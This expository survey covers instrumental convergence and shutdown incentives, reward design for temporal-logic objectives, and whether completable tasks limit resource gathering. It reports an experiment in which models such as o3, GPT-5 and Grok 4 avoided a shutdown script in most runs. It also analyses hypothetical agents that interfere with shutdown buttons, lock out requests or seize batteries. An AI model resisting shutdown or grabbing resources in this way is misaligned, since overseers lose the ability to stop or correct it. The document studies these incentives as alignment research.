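Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses a similar idea as an objection to the theorems. In this thought experiment, designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of trivial states. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states but cannot leave, and each state involves only a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. In the stop/go example, replacing the dark screen with 98 pictures of sheep would cut the chance that "go" is best from 2/3 to 2%.

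Thorstad says that a defender of the theorems has two options. One is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But designers could then easily remove the danger by offering a Dreamland wherever they want an agent to be willing to stop. The other is to say that an intelligent agent would notice that the sheep states are all much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it gives up the original argument. If an agent values a thousand trivial states about as much as one, we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

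The reply about the five googolplex ghosts commits Turner to the first option for an agent whose encoding distinguishes the sheep and for which every permutation of the rewards is equally likely. This is consistent, but few people would expect a real agent to find Dreamland attractive for that reason. The same doubt then applies to the original argument.

Thorstad also argues that we learn little about a given agent by counting permutations. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state in another room gives an agent that goes to that room instead, but the first agent still acts on its own values. The count is relevant only if the agent could easily have ended up with the swapped values.

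For people, this is often false. Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and who values these at 1 and −100. If blackmail and murder become options too, valued at −150 and −500, helping is best in only a quarter of the permutations of these values, down from half. But the person is hardly any more likely to commit a crime. The theorems don't include upbringing, training or any other process that produces values, so they can't show which permutations were realistic possibilities.

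### Counting features instead of labels

The best reply to Dreamland and the unread blog is that realistic goals depend on features of a situation. If the only possible features of a final screen are "red", "blue" and "sheep", all 98 sheep pictures count as one outcome, and "go" is again best with probability 2/3. Adding a record of button presses doesn't change this unless the goal includes a feature that depends on the record.

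Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a robot with a random goal, where an untrained neural network computes the reward from camera images. The robot's actions affect its reward only through their outcomes. In their illustration, similar outcomes earn similar rewards, so 98 nearly identical sheep would be worth little more than one. They expect a superintelligent robot with such a goal to rearrange the world in ways that people would find catastrophic. So the concern about arbitrary goals can apply even when similar states earn similar rewards.

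The reply has limits, though. If Dreamland has both red and blue sheep, an agent that cares only about colour has no reason to prefer "go". But an agent that wants a colleague to have coffee can't get that in Dreamland, however many sheep there are. Whether shutdown is worse than carrying on therefore depends on which features the goal involves, and the theorems don't specify them.

Features also make it harder to treat all permutations as equally likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a model by Krakovna and Kramár that does include training. An agent visits some states during training and learns a reward function that leads to the best behaviour there. The model treats all such reward functions as equally likely. The agent must then choose between shutting down and continuing to other states that it never saw in training. If a reward function favours shutdown,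 swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives another function that was just as likely to be learned. With little enough discounting, this second function favours continuing. Adding more such states makes the share of reward functions that favour shutdown as small as one likes.

Thorstad objects that trained agents apply what they have learned to unfamiliar states. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one, because it has learned what theft is. It might similarly have learned to honour requests to shut down. Marklund and colleagues are less optimistic about training. They argue that making an outcome-based goal safe for a very capable agent would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Both positions concern what an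 agent learns, which counting permutations can't determine.

Adding history to the state does help with shutdown requests. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the history. An agent that cares about people's wishes might not mind interfering with the button before anyone asks it to stop, but mind a great deal afterwards. The request is also evidence that carrying on would do harm. One extra bit in the state, recording whether anyone has asked, lets a Markovian reward express "stop if asked, otherwise carry on". The extra bit doesn't make the count favour that goal, because after a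 request "stop" still leads to one final screen and "go" to two.

An experiment that Thorstad discusses shows that a request can greatly change what a model does. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to switch them off. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions also told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. The models could reach the same outcomes each time, so someone looking only at outcomes would have predicted no change. But this was a single task in which carrying on did no significant harm, so it is weak evidence about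 whether an agent would honour a request that conflicted with something it had strong reason to pursue.

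## What does an agent maximise when its task is written in temporal logic?

A designer using a reward machine still has to choose the rewards. Temporal logic lets the designer instead describe which runs count as success, such as those where "whenever someone asks for coffee, the robot eventually delivers it". The agent should then maximise the probability that its run fits the description. But most learning algorithms need rewards, so programmers usually convert the description into rewards, and the agent may end up maximising something other than that probability.

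### Formulas about endless runs

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a language for checking that computer systems behave correctly. Its formulas start from simple statements about a single step, such as "the robot is at the charger". As with reward machines, a labelling function determines which of these are true. "And" (∧), "or" and "not" (¬) combine them, and four operators refer to time:

- X *f* ("next"): *f* is true one step from now.
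- F *f* ("eventually"): *f* is true now or at some later step.
- G *f* ("always"): *f* is true now and at every later step.
- *f* U *g* ("until"): *g* is true now or later, and *f* is true at every step before that.

The formulas of Bacchus and colleagues describe the past up to the present, while LTL formulas describe an infinite run from the present onward. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) translates some standard control exercises into LTL. Keeping a pole balanced is G up, and getting a car to the top of a hill is F goal. Swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is F G up, meaning that from some point on it is always up. The order of the operators matters, because G F up allows the pendulum to fall any number of times as long as it always comes back up.

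Longer formulas can express limited counting. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The formula is (¬*p*) U (*p* ∧ X G ¬*p*), where *p* means "at the petrol station". It requires the car to reach the station and not be there at any later step. The labels in that paper can also depend on the agent's action, so a formula can describe reaching a place without ever using a certain action. What the goal is defined over therefore depends on the labels, as with a reward machine.

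Some tasks have a definite end and others don't:

| Task | Formula | Can a finite run prove success? | Can a finite run prove failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be at the charger now and on the next step | charger ∧ X charger | Yes | Yes |
| Reach the charger | F charger | Yes | No |
| Stay off the stairs | G ¬stairs | No | Yes |
| Visit the charger again and again | G F charger | No | No |

A robot that hasn't reached the charger after a million steps may still reach it, because "eventually" has no deadline. Yang and colleagues call a formula *finitary* if some fixed number of steps is enough to decide, for every run, whether the formula holds. Only the first formula in the table is finitary.

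### Automata that read endless runs

A program can translate any LTL formula into an automaton, usually a Büchi automaton, which has states and transitions like a reward machine but marks some transitions as accepting instead of assigning rewards. It accepts a run if the run uses accepting transitions infinitely often.

For the task "whenever someone asks for coffee, the robot eventually delivers it", the automaton needs only two states, one for when somebody is waiting and one for when nobody is. These are the two values of the bit that made the coffee robot's reward Markovian. The accepting transitions are those that end with nobody waiting. The robot answers every request if the run uses these transitions infinitely often, and otherwise leaves somebody waiting forever.

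For the version of LTL that describes finite runs, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) note in *DeepDFA* that translating a formula can produce an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, but that the automaton is often quite small in practice.

F G up needs a different kind of automaton, because no finite part of the run is enough to tell whether the pendulum has fallen for the last time. One solution is a *limit-deterministic* automaton, which starts in a waiting state and can at some point jump to a checking state. The jump is a guess that the pendulum will stay up from then on, so the run fails if the pendulum falls after that. During learning, the jump becomes an extra action for the agent, and a good policy takes it only once the pendulum is steady.

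The automaton and the environment then form a product, as with reward machines. An *end component* is a group of product states in which the agent can stay for ever and keep returning to every state. It is accepting if it contains an accepting transition. With probability 1, every run ends up circulating in some end component, so the highest achievable chance of success is the highest achievable chance of reaching an accepting one, where the agent can stay and keep using the accepting transition. This turns a goal over endless histories into the goal of reaching certain product states and staying among them.

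### A probability instead of a sum

For a policy $\pi$, a labelling function $L$ and a formula $\phi$, the *satisfaction probability* is

$$V_\phi(\pi) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi\big[\,L(s_0)\,L(s_1)\,L(s_2)\cdots \text{ satisfies } \phi\,\big].$$

One can read the agent as maximising average utility, where a run is worth 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. All successful runs are worth the same, so a robot that delivers coffee after a year does as well as one that delivers it after a minute, and a robot that visits its charger every decade does as well as one that visits it every hour.

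Rewarding an agent for each accepting transition is not the same as rewarding it for satisfying the task. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 50% chance of taking one at every step and a 50% chance of never taking one. The first satisfies the task with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5. If each accepting transition earns a reward of 1, the first policy averages 0.1 per step and the second 0.5, so a learner that maximises average reward chooses the second policy, even though it is less likely to satisfy the task.

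### What discounting does to "eventually"

Suppose the coffee robot's only task is to reach the kitchen. A ramp gets it there for certain on the 50th step. A staircase gets it there on the 5th step with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot falls and never arrives. The ramp has the higher satisfaction probability, 1 against 0.8.

Now a programmer gives the robot a reward of 1 for arriving, with discount factor $\gamma$. The ramp is worth $\gamma^{49}$ and the stairs $0.8\,\gamma^{4}$:

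| Discount factor | Value of the ramp | Value of the stairs | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.525 | Stairs |
| 0.99 | 0.611 | 0.768 | Stairs |
| 0.999 | 0.952 | 0.797 | Ramp |

The robot prefers the ramp only if $\gamma^{45}$ is greater than 0.8, which requires a discount factor above about 0.995. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes the stairs, which would be sensible if each step carried a 1% chance of ending the episode before it arrived.

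Raising the discount factor fixes this example but not every one. If the ramp takes 500 steps, the threshold rises to about 0.9995, and a robot with a discount factor of 0.999 takes the stairs again. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for "reach the goal". Suppose the states, actions and labels are fixed but the transition probabilities are unknown. For any discounted reward the designer chooses, some transition probabilities make a less reliable policy score higher, because the reliable route can always be slower than the designer allowed for. The same holds for "avoid".

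The theorem also covers rewards that depend on the whole history. One extra bit of state was enough for the task of heating exactly one room, but no amount of memory helps here, because discounting causes the error.

### Turning formulas into rewards

Early methods took rewards directly from the automaton. One used a Rabin automaton, which has pairs of "good" and "bad" transition sets. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes good transitions infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. The designer picked a pair, then rewarded its good transitions and penalised its bad ones. Hahn and colleagues show how this fails when more than one pair could lead to success.

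In their example, an agent on a two-by-two grid can rest or go. Going takes it at random to the other cell in its row or the other cell in its column. The agent succeeds if it rests for ever in either neighbour of the starting cell, and fails if it enters the fourth cell. The best policy is to go once and then rest, which always succeeds. If the agent is rewarded only for resting in one particular neighbour, it will leave the other one and risk entering the fourth cell. When both moves are equally likely, it then succeeds only two thirds of the time.

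Hahn and colleagues add a sink state, which the agent can't leave, to a limit-deterministic automaton. Each accepting transition sends the agent to the sink with a small probability $1-\zeta$, and the agent earns a reward only for being there. A run with endless accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1, however far apart they are, and a run with only $k$ of them reaches it with probability $1-\zeta^k$. The policy that succeeds every ten steps therefore now scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.5.

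The probability $\zeta$ has to be high enough. Suppose one policy visits the charger for ever with probability 0.6 and otherwise never visits it, while another visits it exactly ten times and then stops. The second never satisfies "again and again", but at $\zeta=0.9$ it reaches the sink with probability 0.65, so it ranks above the first, which reaches the sink with probability 0.6. At $\zeta=0.99$ the second policy's chance falls to about 0.10, and the ranking is correct. Hahn and colleagues prove that there is always a threshold for $\zeta$ above which the policy most likely to reach the sink is also the most likely to satisfy the formula.

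The method was tested on 21 small models with up to 122 states, and a program with full access to the models confirmed the learner's probabilities. In one model, the agent chose between a chain full of accepting transitions that led to a dead end and a plain chain that led to success. In theory, every value of $\zeta$ ranks these correctly, but with 20,000 training episodes of 80 steps each, the learner rated the two chains equally at low values. Its estimate for the bad chain reached the true value of 0 only at $\zeta=0.9999$, where an agent needs 10,000 accepting transitions on average to reach the sink.

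A second method, which Alur and colleagues describe, uses two discount factors. At accepting states, the agent earns $1-\gamma_1$ and the program discounts later rewards by $\gamma_1$. Elsewhere, it earns nothing and the program discounts by a factor $\gamma_2$ much closer to 1. If $\gamma_2$ were exactly 1, a run with endless accepting visits would be worth

$$(1-\gamma_1)(1+\gamma_1+\gamma_1^2+\cdots) = 1$$

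however far apart the visits were, and a run with only $k$ visits would be worth $1-\gamma_1^k$, the same expression as in the sink method. This method also works only above a threshold. Alur and colleagues point out that both thresholds depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know, so in practice people pick a large value and hope that it is large enough.

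*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* describes a translation without such a threshold. It uses the average reward per step over an unlimited future, so a slow start doesn't lower the agent's score. Rewards without memory can't express the petrol station task this way, because a single visit doesn't change a long-run average. A car that visits once and then stays away would average the same as a car that never visits. A reward machine with three states (no visits, one visit, more than one) can express it by giving a reward of 1 on every step while the count is one.

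"Again and again" is harder to express as a reward. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only the labels can express it exactly through average reward. Such a machine has to give more reward for constant visits than for none, but a run with very rare visits then earns barely more than a run with none. A learner will therefore prefer constant visits with a small risk of total failure to rare visits that are certain to continue. The 2024 translation avoids this with a machine that also reads the agent's states and actions. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent keeps to one fixed routine that is certain to go on producing visits, however rare they are. The best policies under this reward are also the best for the formula, whatever the transition probabilities.

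### Why practice can't guarantee success

Even with an exact translation of the task into rewards, the agent still has to learn from a finite number of attempts. Researchers often ask for a *probably approximately correct* guarantee, which says that after some number of steps, the learned policy should be within $\varepsilon$ of the best one with probability at least $1-\delta$. That number may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with such guarantees exist for discounted rewards, but Yang and colleagues prove that they exist for LTL only if the formula is finitary.

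Their argument uses two almost identical environments. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability $p$ and the other leads to a dead end with probability $p$. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The two environments differ only in which action is which. The best policy always repeats the right action and reaches the goal with probability 1, while an agent that always repeats the wrong one never gets there. Until the agent has seen at least one move out of the starting state, it can only guess. The chance that $N$ attempts show no such move is $(1-p)^N$, and the guarantee therefore requires

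$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

Reaching 90% confidence takes at least 16 attempts if $p$ is 0.1, about 1,600 if $p$ is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. All these environments have three states and two actions, so no bound that depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and the desired accuracy can cover them all.

The same guess does little harm under discounting. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.001$, always taking the right action is worth only about 0.01, because the goal usually comes so late, so taking the wrong one loses at most that much. With a finitary formula, events that are rare enough hardly ever happen before the deadline. When the objective is satisfaction probability with neither discounting nor a deadline, a difference too small to notice can decide the outcome.

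Alur and colleagues proved a similar result at about the same time for safety tasks such as "never fall". Suppose the robot has to live in one of two rooms, and a fault in one of them knocks it over with a probability of one in a million per step. A thousand steps of practice will almost certainly not reveal the fault, but a robot that stays in the faulty room forever will fall with probability 1, while a robot in the other room never will. Alur and colleagues call such tasks non-robust, because a tiny error in the estimated probabilities can make the worst policy look like the best.

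These are worst-case results, and a designer can avoid them by knowing more about the environment or asking for less. If the designer knows a lower bound on the smallest transition probability, the number of attempts needed is bounded. Yang and colleagues also mention using formulas with deadlines, or an algorithm that reports how far its policy might be from the best one, though the reported gap can be the largest possible. Without such help, the 2024 paper's algorithm still converges to an optimal policy for any LTL formula by solving a series of discounted problems ever more accurately, but no one can bound how long that will take.

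Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on the environment above, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples the algorithms needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

### Learning without restarts

Most of these methods restart the agent many times during training. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, train an agent over one unbroken lifetime. They consider tasks in which no early mistake can rule out success, such as "visit the charger again and again", and environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. Then either the best policy succeeds with probability 1 or success is impossible. Frequent success no longer conflicts with reliable success, because the agent can always recover.

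The agent earns 1 for each accepting transition and can take a penalty to reset the automaton to its starting state. Without resets, one wrong guess about F G up could leave the automaton stuck permanently. The guarantee holds only if the penalty is large enough, and how large depends on the environment. It also covers only policies whose memory is the automaton's state. An agent with unlimited memory could hold the pendulum up for one step and reset, hold it up for two steps and reset, and so on. It would earn the same long-run average as an agent that keeps the pendulum up for ever, but it would fail the task. In the experiments, the method was more effective than methods based on discounting.

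Kazemi and colleagues also let the agent collect an ordinary reward as long as it satisfies the formula. In their example, the agent must keep returning to one state but earns its reward in another. If it collects $k$ rewards between trips, it averages $k/(k+2)$ per step, or 0.98 for $k=98$. If it makes each stay longer than the last, its trips become ever rarer, but it still satisfies the formula and its long-run average reward is 1.

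### Agents that follow new formulas

An agent that takes formulas as input could take on a new task without retraining. LTL2Action, a 2021 method, rewrites the formula after each step so that only the unfinished part remains. Suppose a robot must collect an egg, then a pickaxe, and then reach a door, without touching lava. Once it has the egg, the formula requires only that it collect the pickaxe and then reach the door, still without touching lava. This remaining formula replaces the automaton's state, and a neural network uses it and the current observation to choose actions. DeepLTL, which Jackermeier and Abate published in 2025, instead represents a formula as sequences of things to reach and avoid, and can also handle tasks that never end.

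LTL2Action needs someone to supply the labels. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to infer the labels from images while the agent learns to act. The program runs the classifier's guesses through the automaton for the current formula to predict the rewards, and corrects the classifier when a prediction is wrong. The agent trained on 10,000 formulas, each satisfiable by a finite run. It earned 1 for satisfying a formula, −1 for making success impossible and 0 otherwise. The table gives average undiscounted scores. The earlier method, from 2020, also had no labels.

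| Test | Learned labels | Given labels | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, sequences of the training kind | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid, longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, sequences with something to avoid | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Grid, longer sequences with something to avoid | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| Open plane, more sequences at once | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
| Open plane, sequences with something to avoid | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

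Learning the labels barely reduced performance on the grid and reduced it a little on the open plane. Every method failed on the avoidance tasks on the plane, including the one with given labels, although the classifier there was more than 95% accurate.

A correct formula can also give an agent too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes a robot that must pass through a middle region on its way to a goal, where part of the region is a trap with no way out. The paper's program finds where the agent's attempts fail and tightens the formula, in this case by excluding the trap. Every run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one, so the designer's requirement still holds. But some runs that satisfy the old formula fail the new one, so the agent trains on a narrower task than the one the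 designer wrote.

The score in Pannacci and colleagues' experiments also differs from satisfaction probability. Without discounting, the average score is the probability of satisfying the formula minus the probability of violating it. If an agent's best attempt satisfies the formula 45% of the time and violates it the other 55%, trying scores −0.1 on average and standing still scores 0. An agent that maximises the average score will stand still, even though it can satisfy the formula only by trying.

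## Does a task that can be completed remove the incentive to gather resources?

A robot that earns a point for every cup of coffee it serves can always earn more with more beans, batteries and robots. A robot that maximises the probability of satisfying "eventually deliver the coffee" seems different. The formula is either true or false of a run, so the robot's score can't exceed 1. Once the coffee has arrived, every continuation of the run satisfies the formula, so a second cup adds nothing.

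The ceiling also makes such a robot cautious. If it can already deliver with probability 0.95, no resource can raise that probability by more than 0.05. Suppose it could raid a storeroom for better equipment, with a 6% chance of being caught and switched off for good. Even with perfect equipment, its chance of delivering would then be at most 0.94, so it would not attempt the raid. A robot that earns a point per cup would accept a much higher risk of being switched off for the chance to serve a thousand times as many cups.

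An agent with a task that can be completed has little reason to take large risks to gather resources, but it can still have a reason to gather them when doing so carries no risk.

### Resources that improve the odds

Suppose the robot delivers the coffee with probability 0.95 if it sets off at once, and 0.99 if it first collects a spare battery. A robot that maximises the probability of satisfying its formula collects the battery, even if another robot needs it, because the formula doesn't mention the other robot.

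*Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom's goal is worth 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so overfilling adds no value. But the broom is never quite certain of success, so it keeps fetching water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim.

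Discounting can hide this incentive, as it made the robot prefer the stairs to the slower but safer ramp. Suppose the direct trip takes 8 steps and collecting the battery adds 10. With a reward of 1 on arrival, the robot skips the battery at a discount factor of 0.99 and collects it at 0.999.

If both plans succeed with certainty, the robot is indifferent between them, so it may still take the battery. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, proves a related result about training. When one formula implies another, as "deliver the coffee without taking the battery" implies "deliver the coffee", any policy that satisfies the stricter formula with certainty is optimal for both. A robot trained on the looser formula may therefore leave the battery alone or take it, depending on how the learning algorithm breaks ties.

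### Checking that the task is done

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to test repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each test helps less than the one before, but an agent that maximises its expected score will keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests unless some other action has a higher expected score.

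Suppose the coffee robot is 99% sure that it delivered the right cup, and each check catches 90% of the remaining mistakes in time to correct them. One check raises its chance of success to 0.999, and a second raises it to 0.9999. If the robot's objective subtracted 0.002 for each check, it would check once and stop, because the second check adds only 0.0009. Bostrom allows for this by assuming that acquiring resources has no relevant downside for the agent. That assumption fits an agent that maximizes satisfaction probability well, because electricity and other people's time matter to it only if they change the chance of success.

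Gathering resources might also become easier. Bostrom argues that with mature technology, an agent could launch a single self-reproducing probe and gradually collect resources across much of the universe, so even a tiny gain in certainty might be worth the effort. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's later book, lists this under "infrastructure profusion". Bostrom accepts that his conclusion may not hold for agents that lack such technology or compete with others of similar power.

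The argument also depends on what the agent's goal is about. In the methods of the last section, the agent receives the state of an automaton that tracks the formula. If its goal is for the automaton to accept, it knows when it has succeeded and has nothing left to check. If its goal is about the world, like that of Bostrom's agent, the automaton's state is only evidence of success. For example, if the goal is for a colleague to have coffee, a faulty sensor could make the automaton accept when the colleague has none.

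If an agent is certain that it has finished its task, every action is equally good, so it has no reason to gather more resources, but also no reason to return what it took or to stop. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues studied a related problem in *Be Considerate* (2021). Agents in a grid world had to enter a factory to make a box, and there was only one key. An agent trained only on its own reward made its box and left with the key, so the next agent couldn't make one. The first agent lost a point for each step, so returning the key would have slightly lowered its reward. Under a formula such as "eventually make a box and leave", returning the key would not lower the reward, but the agent would still have no reason to do it.

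### Tasks that never end

"Always keep the vase intact" is a different kind of task, because no finite run can complete it. If the vase has a 0.001 chance of breaking at each step, it survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.37. At a risk of 0.0001 per step, the probability is 0.90. Over an endless run, both probabilities fall to 0. If $p_t$ is the risk at step $t$, given that the vase has survived so far, then

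$$\Pr[\text{the vase survives for ever}] = \prod_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-p_t),$$

and as long as every $p_t$ is below 1, this is above 0 exactly when the risks have a finite sum. If the risk starts at 0.001 and halves at each step, the vase survives for ever with probability 0.998. If the risk at step $t$ is $0.001/t$, the vase survives the first million steps with probability 0.986, but it breaks eventually with probability 1.

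An agent that maximises satisfaction probability therefore has no reason to reduce a constant risk from 0.001 to 0.0001, because the probability is 0 either way. But if it can make the risks shrink fast enough, it has a reason to protect the vase for as long as any risk remains. In a finite MDP this ends, because the best plan is to reach and stay in states where the vase can't break, such as one where it is in a locked case. In the real world, where the people in the room are also a risk to the vase, there may always be another hazard to remove.

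The agent's survival matters here only if it reduces the risk. A robot that has locked the vase away can let someone switch it off without lowering its score, unless it would have helped protect the vase later.

A task that depends on requests can also give a robot an incentive to prevent them. The formula "whenever someone asks for coffee, the robot eventually delivers it" is also true if nobody ever asks. A robot that expects ten requests and serves each one with probability 0.99 has about a 0.90 chance of satisfying the formula. If it can lock the office door so that nobody can ask, its chance is 1.

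Bacchiani has a test for when a clause like this plays no part in an agent's success. In one example, an agent crosses a frozen lake, and if it steps on a certain square, it must later visit a reset square. One route to the goal uses both squares, and another of the same length avoids them. The test treats visiting the reset square as impossible and checks whether the run would still satisfy the formula. The route that avoids both squares passes because it never triggers the reset requirement. The share of successful runs that pass measures how often an agent succeeds without using the clause. For the coffee robot, a high share would suggest that requests had stopped coming, but not why.

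### Deadlines and episodes that end

A deadline rules out resources that take too long to collect. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) gives two simulated agents a task that includes being at a worksite within 60 time units. If the coffee robot has 60 steps, it makes the 18-step trip that includes collecting the spare battery. If it has 15 steps, it would be late if it collected the battery, so it sets off at once.

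Deadlines do more to stop endless checking. If the coffee has to arrive within ten minutes, then after ten minutes the formula is true or false and no later action can change that. An instruction to deliver it "as soon as possible" doesn't have this effect, because the robot would hurry to deliver the coffee but would then lose nothing by checking forever.

If the task ends after 1,000 steps, a robot that has to keep the vase intact still gains a lot from cutting the risk of breakage from 0.001 to 0.0001 per step, but has no reason to protect the vase afterwards. The incentive can reverse if the robot can choose when the run ends. In a finite run, "always" covers only the steps in that run, so if switching itself off ends the run, the robot can guarantee success by doing so while the vase is still intact. A robot with the task "eventually deliver the coffee" would fail if it switched itself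 off before delivering it.

### Settling for a good enough chance

Soares's *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* describes a "Task" as a goal that is bounded in space, in time, in how far the agent can fulfil it and in how much effort it needs. A formula limits how far the agent can fulfil the goal, and a deadline limits the time, but neither limits the effort. MIRI uses the term "mild optimisation" for the unsolved problem of defining precisely what it means for a system not to try too hard.

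One simple proposal is a satisficer, an agent that requires only a certain probability of success, not the highest possible one. If the coffee robot needs only a 0.9 chance of delivering, it can set off at once without the spare battery, but if it needs 0.97, it has to take the battery. The cap has to apply to the probability, because a run is already worth at most 1 and capping its value wouldn't help.

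But at a threshold of 0.9, taking the battery is also acceptable, and so is seizing every battery in the building. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 forum post by Stuart Armstrong, argues that an agent that can modify itself can easily meet its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser never does worse than a satisficer on the same measure, unless others penalise it for being one.

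One commenter gave an example in which the satisficer has to turn itself into a maximiser. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips. On a game show, she tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser, she would refuse the 9, which raises her expected total to 9. Another commenter pointed out that if Sally could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she would plan to refuse the 9 without changing herself.

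Other commenters objected that an agent that already meets its threshold has no reason to change. That seems right, and it makes the post's title too strong. A satisficer may accept becoming a maximiser, but it doesn't generally prefer it. Armstrong replied that the satisficer doesn't prefer the modest plan either, so what it does depends on how it chooses between acceptable plans. A rule such as "use the least energy" would make it leave the battery alone, but the restraint would then come from that rule rather than the threshold. A satisficer might also build a maximiser to do the job, and the maximiser could go on gathering resources after the satisficer had met its threshold.

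Requiring the agent to keep its chance of success above the threshold at all times doesn't help either. Armstrong notes that such an agent could reach the threshold and then blind itself or switch itself off, so that no new information could lower its estimate of that chance.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) gives the agent a target range instead of a minimum, and uses separate safety criteria to choose among the plans that land in the range. If the coffee robot's target is a success probability between 0.93 and 0.97, it can't take the battery and do its best, because its success probability would be 0.99. But it could take the battery and deliberately fail now and then. The range doesn't limit what the agent acquires, so the safety criteria still matter.

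The paper also describes *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best few per cent of the actions that some ordinary policy might take. Suppose that policy would seize all the batteries one time in 10,000. If seizing them gave the best chance of success, a maximiser would do it every time, but a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% would do it at most one time in 1,000. The protection depends on the ordinary policy, because a harmful plan that this policy often follows can remain likely.

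A threshold also does not remove the statistical tendency to keep options open. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* notes that many decision rules share this tendency.

### Forbidding particular resources

The designer can extend the formula to, for example, "eventually deliver the coffee, and never take the spare battery". The robot then scores 0 if it takes the battery and 0.95 if it sets off at once. But if it could take a battery out of another robot and deliver with probability 0.98, it would do that instead. If the designer forbade that too, the robot could still unplug a refrigerator to use the socket.

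*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that a designer who foresees that an agent might knock over a vase can penalise doing so. But the designer may not know in advance every effect that needs a penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) calls this a version of the "frame problem" because each action can have many effects, and explicitly penalising every bad one is impractical.

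It also matters whether a clause concerns the state of the world or the agent's own actions. One of Bacchiani's test formulas, for a grid world with an interruption button, requires the agent to reach a goal and requires that "button pressed" is never true. Suppose pressing the button prevents an interruption that would otherwise stop the agent half the time. Without the second requirement, the agent presses the button and always succeeds, but with it, the agent leaves the button alone and succeeds half the time.

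But if the label becomes true no matter who presses the button, the agent also has a reason to keep other people away from it. If the label covers only the agent's own presses, the agent can satisfy the clause with certainty by not pressing. This narrower clause gives the agent no reason to guard anything, but it leaves a loophole because the agent could get somebody else to press the button. MIRI describes a similar loophole in a goal that rewards a system for being suspended. The system could suspend itself but leave another program running to fill the cauldron.

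A general penalty for side effects avoids the need to list them, but it can create new incentives. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an agent penalized for any change to its environment will also resist changes caused by nature or other agents. It then has much the same incentives as the robot that has to keep a vase intact forever.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* instead penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a randomly generated goal. This could discourage the robot from taking the battery, since extra power would help with many other goals. In the paper's experiments, agents trained to preserve their ability to achieve just one such goal completed their task and avoided many side effects.

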